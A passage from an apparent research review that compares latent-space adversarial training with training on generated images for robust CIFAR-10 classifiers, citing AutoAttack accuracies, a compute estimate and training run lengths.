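None of these studies compares latent search with synthetic data at equal compute. The closest comparison is between small networks trained on CIFAR-10 in about the same period. IJSAT, which combines latent and pixel perturbations, reached 47.58% under AutoAttack with a ResNet-18. RobustBench lists a ResNet-18 from *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, trained with generated images, at 55.54%, with 1.4 points more clean accuracy. Some of the 8-point gap must come from training recipes, because a 2022 ResNet-18 whose main improvement was better data augmentation reached 52.48%. The comparison also covers only pixel attacks, where latent training helps least.

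Which approach takes less compute depends on how many times the classifier trains on each image. Suppose a diffusion model needs 50 forward passes to sample an image, a latent search takes five steps through a one-pass generator of the same size, and a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes. The search then takes the equivalent of 15 forward passes each time the classifier trains on an image, while sampling takes 50 passes once per image. Sampling therefore takes less compute in total if each image is used at least four times.

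The record-setting runs are also far longer than the latent-training experiments. Lin and colleagues trained for up to 20 epochs. In the DRA study, the CIFAR-10 runs that used a Wide ResNet and 20 million generated images lasted 2,400 epochs. Each epoch took about two minutes on four H100 graphics cards, for a total of roughly 320 GPU-hours per run. Nobody has yet run a latent search with comparable compute, so we can't tell from the records how much it would add to a classifier that already trains on millions of generated images.
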